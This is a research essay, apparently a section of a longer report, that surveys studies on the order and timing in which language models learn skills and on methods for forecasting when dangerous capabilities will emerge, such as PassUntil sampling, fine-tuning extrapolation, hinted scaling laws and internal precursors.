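If language skills depend on one another, different models should learn them in a similar order. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) call this the Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a word, forming a plural or naming a country's capital, and 38 composite tasks that chain simple ones. One composite task is to write the "-ing" form of a verb in capital letters, so "run" becomes "RUNNING".

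They tested models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. For each model, they used about 20 saved versions, taken no later than one trillion tokens into training. They recorded when each model first exceeded 80 percent accuracy on each task, then compared the resulting orders for every pair of models with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlations for the 45 pairs ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, with an average of 0.81. The models learned copying early, then changes of case, then changes of word form, then translation and other tasks that require knowledge. They learned many of the composite tasks last.

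Part of the agreement may come from the scoring, which tied all the tasks a model never learned for last place. Two models that failed at the same tasks would therefore look more alike. The order was also much less consistent when the researchers defined learning as reaching a fraction of each model's own best score.

Dependence explains only part of the order. In 54 of 76 cases, a composite task appeared after both of its parts or tied with the later one. In 19 cases it came before one of the parts, and in three it came before both. All three involved giving the first letter of a word. A model can't chain two skills before it has either, so these three cases suggest that it solved the composite in some other way, or that the test of the simple task was harder than intended.

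The study also didn't count how often each task comes up in the training data. If the models' training data were similar, similar frequencies could produce a similar order without any dependence. That is less likely to be the whole explanation because two of the models, Amber and Crystal, trained on very different mixtures, one mostly natural language and the other with a focus on code, and their orders still had a correlation of 0.87.

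A stable order would help a forecaster predict which skill usually comes next, but not when, because the amount of training before each skill appeared varied between models. That amount can vary even when models train on the same ordinary text. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a model with 254 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens of symbolic logic, then on about 100 billion tokens of ordinary text. It finished with an average accuracy of 87 percent on 17 of the simple and composite tasks, compared with 77 percent for a model trained only on the text.

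Cheng and colleagues report that the logic model reached 80 percent with 36 billion fewer tokens of text. That figure may depend on a brief peak, since the ordinary model finished below 80 percent. They also kept only tasks on which at least one model that started with symbolic data reached 80 percent, which may favour those models. Still, a model that started with nested brackets instead of logic scored only 80 percent, although it ended with the same loss on ordinary text as the logic model. A forecaster could not have detected the logic model's advantage from the frequency of a skill in the text or from the loss on that text.

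### Capabilities that combine several skills

Most dangerous capabilities require many skills at once. In the simplest case, a capability appears as soon as a model learns the last skill it needs. If a capability needs three skills with frequencies of 10^-6, 10^-7 and 10^-9 per token, and each takes 1,000 uses to learn, the model learns them after 1 billion, 10 billion and 1 trillion tokens respectively. The capability therefore appears at 1 trillion tokens, and a forecaster could overestimate the frequency of the first skill a hundredfold without changing the forecast.

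Suppose a capability needs ten skills that are about equally rare, and each has an even chance of having appeared by a certain scale. If the errors in the ten estimates are independent, the chance that all ten skills have appeared by that scale is 1 in 1,024. Each skill would need a 93 percent chance for the capability to have an even chance. A forecast that uses the latest of the ten best guesses for when each skill appears will therefore tend to be too early, unless the errors are shared, as they would be if the forecaster had misjudged τ for all ten skills.

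A language model may have every skill a capability requires and still lack the capability. In the model of *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024), a language model can acquire an advanced skill only after learning all its prerequisites. It can combine two skills only if they have occurred together in training often enough, through enough different pairs of concepts. More advanced skills need more of these joint occurrences.

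Arora and Goyal, in *A theory for emergence of complex skills in language models* (2023), are more optimistic about models' ability to combine skills. As Liu and colleagues summarize the theory, a fall in the loss implies that a model is improving at individual skills and at combinations of them, and competence at both emerges at the same rate. If so, a model would not need examples of each combination.

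Counting supports that conclusion. Ten thousand skills can form about 400 trillion different sets of four, far more than a corpus of a few trillion tokens could contain examples of. If models can handle arbitrary sets of four skills, they must be able to combine skills they have never seen together.

These views lead to very different forecasts. For example, a user might ask a model to explain a percentage calculation in Norwegian, in rhyme and in a table. Suppose each of these four skills is relevant to one prediction in a thousand, the skills occur independently, and the example threshold τ is 1,000.

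| What the model must see 1,000 times | Frequency | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each skill on its own | 10^-3 | 1 million tokens |
| Every pair of skills together | 10^-6 | 1 billion tokens |
| All four skills together | 10^-12 | 1 quadrillion tokens |

The numbers are invented, and related skills occur together more often than they would by chance, which would narrow the gap. But a forecaster who searched a trillion tokens for the whole combination would expect to find one example, and might conclude that the ability was far off. A model that can combine skills freely could have had the ability almost from the start.

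In Liu and colleagues' experiments, models usually learned composite tasks after their component tasks, although they can have seen few examples of many of the combinations. Scores on composites that involved spelling a word backwards mostly stayed near zero throughout training, presumably because one hard step held back the whole task. The researchers also tried to predict each composite's learning curve from those of other tasks. When they used only simple tasks, the average error increased in all nine models they tested, which suggests that combining skills takes some additional learning. These composites had only a few steps, however, and small errors can accumulate in a capability with hundreds of steps.

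A forecaster can avoid some of this uncertainty by testing existing models on each part of a capability separately. There is no need to estimate the frequency of parts that the models already have. If one part is missing and much rarer than the rest, its frequency is the one worth estimating. If the models already have every part, the forecaster can't tell from skill frequencies when the models will be able to combine them.

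## Sharp jumps beneath a smooth average loss

Learning a rare skill barely changes a model's aggregate loss, regardless of the order in which the model learns its skills, as the example in the first section showed. The quantization model gives a general formula for the size of this change.

### How little one skill shows

The n-th skill lowers the loss by b − a on a share p_n of predictions, so it removes (b − a) × p_n from the average. By the loss formula in the second section, the reducible loss at that point is about (b − a) / (α × ζ(α+1)) × n^-α. Dividing the first quantity by the second cancels almost everything:

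share of the reducible loss that the n-th skill removes ≈ α / n

With α at 0.083 and n at one million, that share is about one part in 12 million. If the reducible loss is 0.71 nats, as it is for the 1-billion-parameter model in the first section, learning the millionth skill lowers the loss by 6 × 10^-8 nats.

Even a large number of new skills lowers the loss only slightly. If n grows tenfold, 90 percent of the model's skills are new, but with α at 0.083 the reducible loss falls by only 17 percent, because 10^-0.083 is 0.83. With α at 0.348, it would fall by 55 percent.

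Chance changes the loss far more than one skill does. Every training run starts from a random seed, a number that determines the initial parameters and the order of the data, and two runs with different seeds don't end with exactly the same loss. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied ten seeds at each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Training was mostly stable. Only two of the 50 runs had unusual test accuracy for their size, and both had sudden spikes in the loss. But even a difference of 0.001 nats between two runs would be about 17,000 times the contribution of the millionth skill. Two such runs could differ in thousands of skills, and we couldn't tell from their losses.

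Pythia models of the same size trained with different random seeds had similar accuracy on two sets of science questions, but they often chose different answers. Their agreement settled at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Taking the loss apart

Michaud and colleagues recorded the loss of Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters on each of about 10 million tokens. On some tokens, the loss dropped abruptly at one model size, which would fit a single skill. On most, it fell at several sizes, which they attributed to several skills. The theory can explain both patterns, so the curves are weak evidence that skills are discrete. A gradual curve would look the same if the models had gradually become better at one skill.

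The losses also did not divide into two groups, unlike in the parity problem, where a network either has the skill or guesses. Losses near zero were the most common, and larger models reached them on more tokens, but these tokens added almost nothing to the average. Most of the average came from tokens with losses of roughly 3.5 to 7 nats, where the model gave the correct token a probability between 3 percent and 0.1 percent.

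Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, did this on a much larger scale, with more than 110 training runs, models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion training tokens. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the loss of each token in a fixed validation set. Each curve gives the size and sharpness of the drop in loss, and the token's learning time, when its loss falls fastest.

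They then tested which of these determines the shape of the aggregate curve. When they gave every token the same average drop and kept only the learning times, they still closely reproduced how fast the aggregate loss fell. This worked for the stages of a single run, for models trained on increasing amounts of data, and for models of increasing size. The learning times roughly followed a power law, with many tokens learned early and progressively fewer later.

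This is good evidence that the aggregate loss falls smoothly because tokens improve at different times, but weaker evidence that skills are all-or-nothing. A fitted S-curve has a centre even if the loss fell slowly, and the median drop in loss was only about 0.8. If the loss is measured in nats, a drop of that size multiplies the probability of the correct token by about 2.3, which is much less than we would expect if a model went from lacking a skill to mastering it.

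Wang and colleagues also compared when the model learned each token with how often that token occurs in the corpus. On average, the model learned common tokens earlier than rare ones, and this trend held across the whole range of frequencies with small fluctuations. This result, from ordinary text, is in the direction the frequency theory predicts. But they counted the raw frequency of tokens, not the effective frequency of skills, and they compared averages over groups of tokens, which don't show how well frequency predicts when the model learns any one token.

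Late learning was also associated with factors other than frequency. The model learned general web text, books and papers early, and code and explicit reasoning late. It was slower to learn tokens that it could predict only from a long stretch of preceding text. When the researchers gave more weight to samples whose tokens the model was about to learn, the validation loss fell 11 percent faster, so a learning time measured under one data schedule may not hold under another.

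Even the loss on a single token can hide a jump if predicting that token depends on several skills. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) presents POLCA, a method for finding such jumps. Training moves a model's parameters through a space with millions of dimensions. POLCA splits this movement into separate directions and estimates how much the movement along each direction changed the loss on each token. It then groups tokens whose loss changed at similar times along the same direction.

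Kangaslahti and colleagues tested POLCA on a model with 9 million parameters that was learning to add three-digit numbers. Carrying is a skill used at several digit positions in the sum. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the carries, which never made up more than 51 percent of a group. With POLCA, one group was 97 percent carries. About 36 percent of the POLCA groups improved suddenly after the average loss had levelled off, while none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves did. In a model with 40 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, they found similar hidden jumps for points of grammar, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

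These jumps are in components of the loss, though, and one component can jump while the model's predictions change gradually. Some movements also helped with one kind of phrase and hurt with a similar kind. So POLCA can detect an abrupt change during training that a user of the model would not have noticed. The researchers have applied it only to small models, partly because finding the directions takes a lot of computation.

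### When a capability jumps and when it climbs

A forecaster cares about whole capabilities more than individual tokens. Whether a capability improves sharply depends on how its skills combine and how far apart in training the model learns them.

A capability that needs all of its skills appears only after the last one is learned, but performance on a task that gives partial credit can rise in steps. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) showed this in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* with 32 artificial tasks, each of which combined its own parity with a parity shared by all the tasks. A network that has learned only a task's own parity can work out the answer for half of the inputs and has to guess on the rest. In the task they used as an illustration, the loss fell to about half a bit, as expected for a half-solved task, and stayed there until the network learned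 the shared parity, when it fell again.

In another experiment, with 64 single-skill tasks, losses on the tasks dropped sharply at different times, so the average loss again fell smoothly. The drop in the average was 22.6 times as broad as the drop for the median task. A benchmark that averages over many separate skills would be smooth for the same reason.

The table compares three invented tests of 100 questions each. It assumes that a model learns a skill after seeing 1,000 uses of it in training, and then correctly answers any question that needs that skill.

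| What the questions need | Frequency per token | Data over which the score rises from 0 to 100 percent |
|---|---|---|
| The same missing skill for every question | 10^-8 | a jump at 100 billion tokens |
| A different fact for each question, all of similar rarity | 5 × 10^-9 to 2 × 10^-8 | 50 billion to 200 billion tokens |
| A different fact for each question, of very different rarity | 10^-9 to 10^-6 | 1 billion to 1 trillion tokens |

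In the last row, if the frequencies are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, each tenfold increase in data adds about 33 points, so a forecaster could extrapolate the score from small models. In the first row, every model trained on fewer than 100 billion tokens scores zero, and a forecaster can't tell from those scores how close the jump is.

Many dangerous capabilities probably resemble the first row more than the last, because an operation such as a break-in usually needs all of its parts. However, the user's own skill can smooth the jump. An expert who can do the part the model can't will benefit from the model earlier than a novice does, so the same capability may appear at different scales for different users.

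### Does the jump come from the scoring?

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many reported jumps come from how researchers score models. As *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarizes the argument, the probability of correct reasoning may rise smoothly with scale while an all-or-nothing score appears to jump. When Schaeffer and colleagues re-plotted results with continuous measures, most curves became smooth.

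Tasks with many steps show how a capability can jump sharply while average loss falls smoothly. Suppose a model must get all 50 steps of a task right, and its errors are independent. If its accuracy per step is x, its chance of finishing the task is x^50.

| Accuracy per step | Average errors in 50 steps | Chance of finishing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5 | 0.5 percent |
| 0.95 | 2.5 | 7.7 percent |
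| 0.97 | 1.5 | 21.8 percent |
| 0.98 | 1 | 36.4 percent |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 60.5 percent |

Accuracy per step rises by 9 percentage points, while success on the whole task rises more than a hundredfold. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) points out that a curve like this looks most like a jump when researchers have measured only a few points on it. GPT-3 had no version between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so its rise from 8 to 80 percent on three-digit addition may have been less sudden than it looks on a plot.

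The table doesn't show how much more compute the rise takes. Going from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the error rate to a tenth. If ten times as much compute halves the error rate, that takes about 2,000 times as much compute, and few people would call that a jump. If the error rate falls in proportion to compute, ten times as much is enough. The scoring can make a rise steeper, but how suddenly the capability appears still depends on how fast the model improves on each step.

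Schaeffer and colleagues accepted that some real discontinuities could exist. Their 2023 paper found that 8 percent of the datasets with the sharpest jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, remained emergent, according to *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025). *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested the objection on multiple-choice exam questions in English (MMLU) and Chinese (C-Eval). It replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct answer, and then with the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the right answer. Both measures still improved suddenly once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level.

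The jump on MMLU is a fair counterexample to the claim that smooth measures always remove jumps. It may be weaker evidence about what models know, because part of it comes from models learning to answer in the multiple-choice format. A model can know a fact long before it learns to reply with the letter of the right option.

The 50-step calculation also assumes that errors fall at random among the steps. Suppose a model gets 49 steps right every time but always fails the fiftieth because it lacks a skill. Its average accuracy per step is 98 percent, but its chance of finishing is zero, not the 36 percent that random errors would give. When it learns the skill, its average accuracy rises by two points while its success rate goes from 0 to 100 percent. Averaging over steps can hide a missing skill just as averaging over tokens does. A smooth average is therefore poor evidence that nothing changed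 abruptly, unless someone has checked the steps individually.

The dispute is unresolved. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that continuous measures smooth out some jumps but not others.

For safety, the all-or-nothing score is often the right one, even when it exaggerates the change inside the model. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) notes that Schaeffer and colleagues never argued against using such scores. Someone trying to break into a bank's network needs the whole attack to work, however high the average accuracy per step. If accuracy per step rises from 0.95 to 0.98 from one model to the next, the share of 50-step attacks that succeed rises from one in 13 to more than one in three. A finer measure might have given some warning, but the added danger is real even if the underlying change was smooth.

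Attackers who can easily retry may benefit well before the jump. With a 0.90 chance of success per step, only about 1 in 200 attempts succeeds, but 200 independent attempts have a 64 percent chance of at least one success. This assumes that failed attempts don't alert the target. If the model lacks a necessary skill, though, retrying may achieve nothing.

### Chance differences between training runs

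Two training runs that differ only in their random seed can end up on opposite sides of a jump. A model's size and training data therefore don't fully determine its capabilities, although the discussion so far has assumed that they do. Michaud and colleagues suspected that variation between seeds might be why their parity results for network size were noisy.

Zhao and colleagues studied this by training hundreds of small transformers on the same tasks. In one task, they trained networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds at each network size. At many sizes, the networks either learned to handle the longer numbers or mostly failed, with few in between. As the networks grew, the share that succeeded generally rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success.

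With only one network trained at each size, the same experiment could have produced a smooth curve or a sudden jump, depending on the seed. The smallest size at which any network succeeded was three layers when the researchers varied depth and two attention heads per layer when they varied width. Most runs failed at these sizes, so a forecaster who waited for a typical run to succeed would have put the capability's first appearance too late.

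The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues measured the highest loss on any token of the answer, which changes continuously, so all-or-nothing scoring didn't create them. In a second task, counting from one number to another, average accuracy fell over a range of network widths before it rose again. Fewer runs succeeded in that range, although the successful ones kept improving. So the probability of a capability need not rise with scale.

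They also tried a more realistic model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. Training it from scratch many times would have taken too much compute, so they reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values with 80 different seeds, then continued training all its parameters on news text mixed with MMLU questions. The questions have four options, so random guessing gets about 25 percent right.

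| Share of MMLU questions in the data | Accuracy across the 80 seeds |
|---|---|
| 5 percent | mostly near 0 |
| 10 percent | two groups, one near 0 and one at 25 percent or higher |
| more than 20 percent | all around 25 percent or higher |

The group near zero had failed to learn to give a valid answer, so the experiment mostly measures whether models learned the answer format. A larger model with 1.5 billion parameters consistently scored around 25 percent or higher with 10 percent MMLU data. The smaller model's loss on MMLU also formed separate groups, but its loss on the training data formed a single smooth peak. The aggregate loss of the 80 models therefore did not reveal that they fell into two groups.

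Scale doesn't always remove the element of chance. Zhao and colleagues trained models on questions that fitted both the correct English grammar rule and a simpler rule based on word order. They then tested the models on sentences where the rules differed. With three layers, accuracy clustered around 70 percent, because the models applied neither rule consistently. Models with six layers were more consistent. Most of the 80 scored 100 percent, but some scored zero because they consistently applied the wrong rule.

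In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for similar chance effects in language models given ordinary pretraining. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each, and found when in training each model first completed a given prompt correctly. The tasks were simple, such as copying a string, continuing a numbered list, or working out which of two people in a sentence received something.

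All ten models at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million learned to copy the string, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied widely even among models of the same size. In each model that learned it, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved version of the model and the next. Over most of training, those versions were 1,000 steps apart, which is about 2 billion tokens or 0.7 percent of the run. Since probability is continuous, all-or-nothing scoring can't explain these jumps.

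Baherwani and colleagues traced the jumps to attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to select which earlier tokens inform a prediction. A model has many attention heads, each with its own pattern of selection. The researchers copied the patterns of 16 heads from the first version of a model that could do a task into the version just before it. This recovered most of the missing performance, which is strong evidence that the earlier version lacked little except the right attention patterns.

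Experiments on artificial tasks suggested why these patterns are hard to find. In one task, each new value depended on only three neighbouring values in an earlier row, but networks made no progress in 10,000 steps when the rows were 512 values long. When the researchers biased attention towards the right positions, the networks started to improve after about 100 steps, however long the rows were. Models with more heads also learned better, perhaps because each head searches for a pattern separately. If so, when a skill appears depends partly on how hard the relevant tokens are to find, which counting the skill's uses would not measure. This explanation fits Wang and colleagues' observation that models learn long-context tokens late.

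These results come from elementary tasks and models with fewer than a billion parameters. Each main test used a single prompt. Different prompts for the same task became solvable at different times, so an average over many prompts would rise more gradually.

Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that the loss on a given token fell at similar times in three runs with different seeds. The two findings could both be right if most tokens in ordinary text depend on widely used skills that every run learns on roughly the same schedule, while a capability that requires one hard-to-find attention pattern depends more on luck. Neither study tested rare skills in very large models, and repeating a large training run dozens of times to do so would be extremely expensive.

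### A forecast as a probability

A forecast should therefore give the probability that a model trained at each scale has the capability, rather than a single scale at which the capability appears. Zhao and colleagues recommend predicting both the chance that a run succeeds and how well a successful run performs. For a dangerous capability, the risk is very different if every run scores 40 percent than if half score 80 percent and the rest score zero, but the expected accuracy is 40 percent in both cases.

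The table uses invented numbers to show how a forecaster could combine random variation between training runs with uncertainty about the skill's frequency. The forecaster gives a 25 percent probability to a frequency of 10^-8, 50 percent to 10^-9 and 25 percent to 10^-10. The basic data requirement is 1,000 uses, at which half of all runs learn the skill. With 100 uses, 5 percent of runs learn it, and with 10,000 uses, 95 percent do. Practically no runs learn it with 10 uses or fewer, and practically all learn it with 100,000.

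| Training tokens | If p = 10^-8 | If p = 10^-9 | If p = 10^-10 | Forecast probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 5 percent | 0 | 0 | 1 percent |
| 100 billion | 50 percent | 5 percent | 0 | 15 percent |
| 1 trillion | 95 percent | 50 percent | 5 percent | 50 percent |
| 10 trillion | 100 percent | 95 percent | 50 percent | 85 percent |
| 100 trillion | 100 percent | 100 percent | 95 percent | 99 percent |

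The forecast probability that a model has the capability rises over a wide range of data, even though the capability may appear suddenly in any one run. Reporting only the best guess of a trillion tokens would leave out the 15 percent chance that a model has the skill after 100 billion.

The chance that some model has the skill is higher when several developers train at the same scale. If five developers each train one model on 100 billion tokens of similar data, the probability that at least one model has the skill is about 36 percent. This is lower than the 56 percent that five fully independent chances of 15 percent would give, because all five runs depend on the same unknown frequency.

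The forecaster can update these probabilities after testing a model, and finding the skill is more informative than not finding it. If the first model trained on 100 billion tokens has the skill, the probability that p is 10^-8 rises from 25 to 83 percent. If the model lacks the skill, that probability falls to 15 percent.

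## Forecasts from measured behaviour and internal signs

The probabilities in the last example all depended on a guess about the skill's frequency. Other forecasting methods avoid that guess by measuring existing models. Forecasters look for traces of a capability that ordinary tests miss, or for changes inside a model that precede the capability. A fair test compares the forecasts with results from models or training runs that were not used to fit the method.

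### Very small success rates

A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts will usually score zero on a test that allows one attempt, just like a model that can never solve it. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, separated the two cases with a procedure called PassUntil. For each question, a program samples answers until one or two pass an automatic check or it reaches a fixed maximum, such as 100,000 attempts. The estimated success rate is the number of passes divided by the number of attempts.

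To extrapolate these rates, Hu and colleagues start from the loss. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the negative logarithm of the success rate is roughly the sum of the losses on those tokens. If each of those losses falls towards zero as the same power of the number of parameters N, then

−ln(success rate) = c × N^-g

where c and g are constants that the forecaster fits to small models. Suppose one model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts and a model ten times larger succeeds once in 10,000. The left-hand side falls from 11.5 to 9.2, or by a factor of 0.8. Two more tenfold increases in size would bring it to 7.4 and then 5.9, which are success rates of 0.06 and 0.3 percent. A test with 100 questions and one attempt at each would probably give all four models a score of zero.

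Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and one on code mixed with other text. They fitted the curve to models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and used it to forecast the success rate of the largest.

| Task | Training data | Forecast | Actual | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing short programs | code | 5.987 percent | 5.990 percent | 0.05 percent |
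| Writing short programs | mixed | 4.40 percent | 4.28 percent | 3 percent |
| Working out dates | mixed | 0.352 percent | 0.346 percent | 2 percent |
| Naming films from emojis | mixed | 0.311 percent | 0.261 percent | 19 percent |

These are good forecasts of abilities that many tests would barely detect. But the extrapolation was short, because the largest model had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and about 2.6 times the compute. The forecasts also used a separate curve for each question, and the loss on the correct answer where small models passed too rarely. A single curve fitted to the average success rate missed by 9 to 21 percent.

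The formula failed on eight other tasks, in which the model has to pick up an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt. On five, the success rate accelerated more than the formula allows. On the other three, the smallest models never passed in 100,000 attempts. Hu and colleagues fitted curves to these tasks only after seeing the results, and say they are still far from predicting such results.

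Hu and colleagues also proved that having many steps can't explain the acceleration. If success on each step follows the formula, the hardest step increasingly limits the whole task, and progress slows. They suspect instead, on evidence they call superficial, that a model can contain two mechanisms for the same task, and that the one that improves faster with size eventually takes over. If so, small models' successes come largely from the slower-improving mechanism, and a forecast based on them will be too low.

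PassUntil also works poorly on multiple-choice questions, because lucky guesses hide small improvements. It requires checking the answers too, which is practical for 100,000 pieces of code that a program can run, but not for 100,000 laboratory protocols that someone would have to try out.

### Fine-tuning small models on the task

Some models fail however many attempts they get, but succeed after fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples of the task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used this to estimate when larger models would succeed without it. They describe each model by its pretraining loss L, and performance on a task by a line that is flat and then rises:

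performance = B + A × max(E − L, 0)

B is the level of guessing, A is the slope, and E is the loss at which performance starts to improve. Fine-tuning moves E to a higher loss, so that weaker models can do the task, and more examples move it further. With m examples, they found that

E(m) = E_0 + k × (ln m)^a

fits well, where E_0, k and a are constants. The forecaster fine-tunes small models on different amounts of data, fits the constants, and reduces m to the handful of solved examples that an ordinary test puts in the prompt. The result is the loss at which models should start to succeed without fine-tuning.

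Snell and colleagues fitted this to saved versions of the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA, an open language model, and tested the forecasts on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. The tasks were MMLU exam questions, school maths problems (GSM8K), common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) and judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA). All four forecasts came within 0.1 nats of the true value. The researchers then removed the most advanced of the small models to see how early the method would have worked. It could forecast over a 4.3-fold increase in compute for MMLU, 3.9-fold for GSM8K, 2.3-fold for CoLA and 1.9-fold for CommonsenseQA.

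An error of 0.1 nats matters over such short distances. Under the refitted scaling law in the first section, lowering the loss by 0.1 takes 2.3 times the compute for a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, and about 9 times for one with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens. OpenLLaMA's curve will differ, and many of the actual errors were well below 0.1. Still, a forecast could meet this standard and be off by about as much compute as the distance it was meant to cover.

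The method also detected the effect of different training data. A second OpenLLaMA series, trained on another mixture of text, began to succeed on MMLU at a higher loss than the first, as results from the fine-tuned small models had indicated. For a harder test, Snell and colleagues used APPS, a set of programming problems on which Meta's LLaMA 2 models scored between 0.04 and 0.16 percent. They forecast that a LLaMA 2 model would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check the forecast because the largest LLaMA 2 model had 70 billion parameters.

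Fine-tuning on a skill resembles raising its frequency in the training data, because both give the network more examples of the skill. Suppose a skill has a frequency p of one in a billion tokens and a threshold τ of 1,000 examples. A model trained on 300 billion tokens has had 300 examples and needs 700 more from fine-tuning. A model trained on 600 billion needs 400. A line through these two points reaches zero at a trillion tokens, where the skill would appear without fine-tuning. The steepness of the line gives p, and the number of examples needed at zero tokens gives τ, so the forecaster can estimate both without searching the training data.

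In real fine-tuning, the measured relation is a power of ln m instead of a straight line, and one fine-tuning example doesn't have the same effect as one use of the skill in pretraining. The number of examples needed also falls as the model's general knowledge improves, as Marosi and Antal found when they restored withheld skills. A forecaster who attributed the whole fall to uses of the skill itself would overestimate p. Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up the formation of a skill or brings out one that the model already has. In the second case, a forecaster could infer little about the skill's frequency from the number of examples.

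The method also requires examples of the task, and these are risky to collect for a dangerous capability. Snell and colleagues expect fine-tuning to work less well for tasks that combine many skills, such as those an agent carries out on its own over many steps.

### Giving models part of the answer

A forecaster can also make the task easier without further training. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) does this in three ways. The first puts the beginning of a worked solution in the prompt. The second includes the whole solution but masks a share of the words. The third adds a stronger "teacher" model's predictions to those of the model under test at every token.

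Larger hints raise scores smoothly, even for models that score near zero without help. On GSM8K, the Delphi series of models stayed near zero until they had used 10^22 arithmetic operations in training. With half of the solution's words visible, every model from 9 × 10^18 operations upwards scored above 7 percent. Because more help acts much like more compute, the researchers fitted both in a single S-shaped formula, whose central term is

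β_1 × (log of compute) + β_2 × (hint level) + β_3

They fitted it to small models at every hint level, then set the hint level to zero and the compute to that of a larger model.

A forecast using the teacher version, fitted to models of up to 10^20 operations, came within 3 percentage points of the 25.9 percent scored by a model with 10^23. A standard curve fitted only to scores without hints was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when models of up to 10^22 operations were included. Across five combinations of model family and test, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without.

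A thousandfold extrapolation from scores near zero is a large advance over fine-tuning, but it comes from one series of models on one test, and the target was a single training run. The main results also exclude families in which every model scored zero, so they can't show how often the method forecasts a capability that then fails to appear. The method usually needs worked solutions, too. Developers could write these for a capability that human experts already have, although a file of complete solutions to dangerous tasks would need protection. There would be no solutions to reveal for an ability that nobody has.

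### Rare outputs of a finished model

Jones and colleagues also extrapolate from small probabilities, but for a finished model. They forecast exposure (how likely a behaviour is to appear over many queries), not the scale at which a model learns a skill.

Jones and colleagues measure the probability q that the model responds with the behaviour to each query in a test set. Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest q, and a larger set of queries will probably include one with a higher q still. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that −ln(−ln q) for the worst of n queries rises linearly with ln n. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest values in the test set and extend it to larger n.

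Suppose the worst query in 100 has a q of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has a q of one in 10,000. Then −ln q has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, the worst query in 100,000 will produce the behaviour 1.7 percent of the time, although no query in the test was likely to produce it even once.

They generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 of them, and forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 percent of the time. They were too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries. In most of these tests, the behaviour was producing one specific harmful sentence, whose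 probability takes little compute to calculate. A smaller experiment that sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword also gave accurate forecasts.

Jones and colleagues scored the method on new queries, but these went to the same models and came from the same source as the test queries. Real attackers change their approach when one fails, and the study did not test how accurate the forecasts remain when the kind of query changes.

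### Warning signs during training

Another method is to look inside a model during training for a precursor, an internal structure or measurable signal that forms before a capability does. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), a single-author preprint on small models, used a precursor to forecast induction. Induction is the ability to predict that when a token reappears in a text, whatever followed it earlier will follow it again. For example, if a text has mentioned "Dr Okafor" once, a model with induction will predict "Okafor" after the next "Dr".

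A transformer typically does this with two attention heads. The first, called a previous-token head, attends from each token to the one before it. The second, in a later layer, uses that information to find the earlier match. The previous-token head has to form first, so Howe used it as the precursor.

Howe trained 30 small two-layer transformers, differing only in random seed, on an artificial language with repeated sequences. The models acquired induction after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. When the precursor crossed a fixed threshold predicted the order in which they acquired it almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.977 and a median lead of 975 steps, or about 15 percent of training. A rule based on the training loss predicted the order equally well, but its median lead was only 50 steps, when induction was already appearing.

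After calibrating on half of the runs, Howe forecast a 300-step window for each of the other 15, and induction appeared inside the window every time. The forecasts succeeded partly because the runs were so similar. Guessing the middle of the range for every run would never have been wrong by more than 875 steps.

To check for false alarms, Howe also trained 15 models that could not acquire induction. Ten trained on the same language without repetition, and five had only one layer, which is too few for the two-head mechanism. None set off the alarm. With the rule fixed in advance, Howe then tested ten runs of a wider model with less repetition and ten runs on a new version of the language. Induction appeared inside the forecast window in all ten of the first set and nine of the second.

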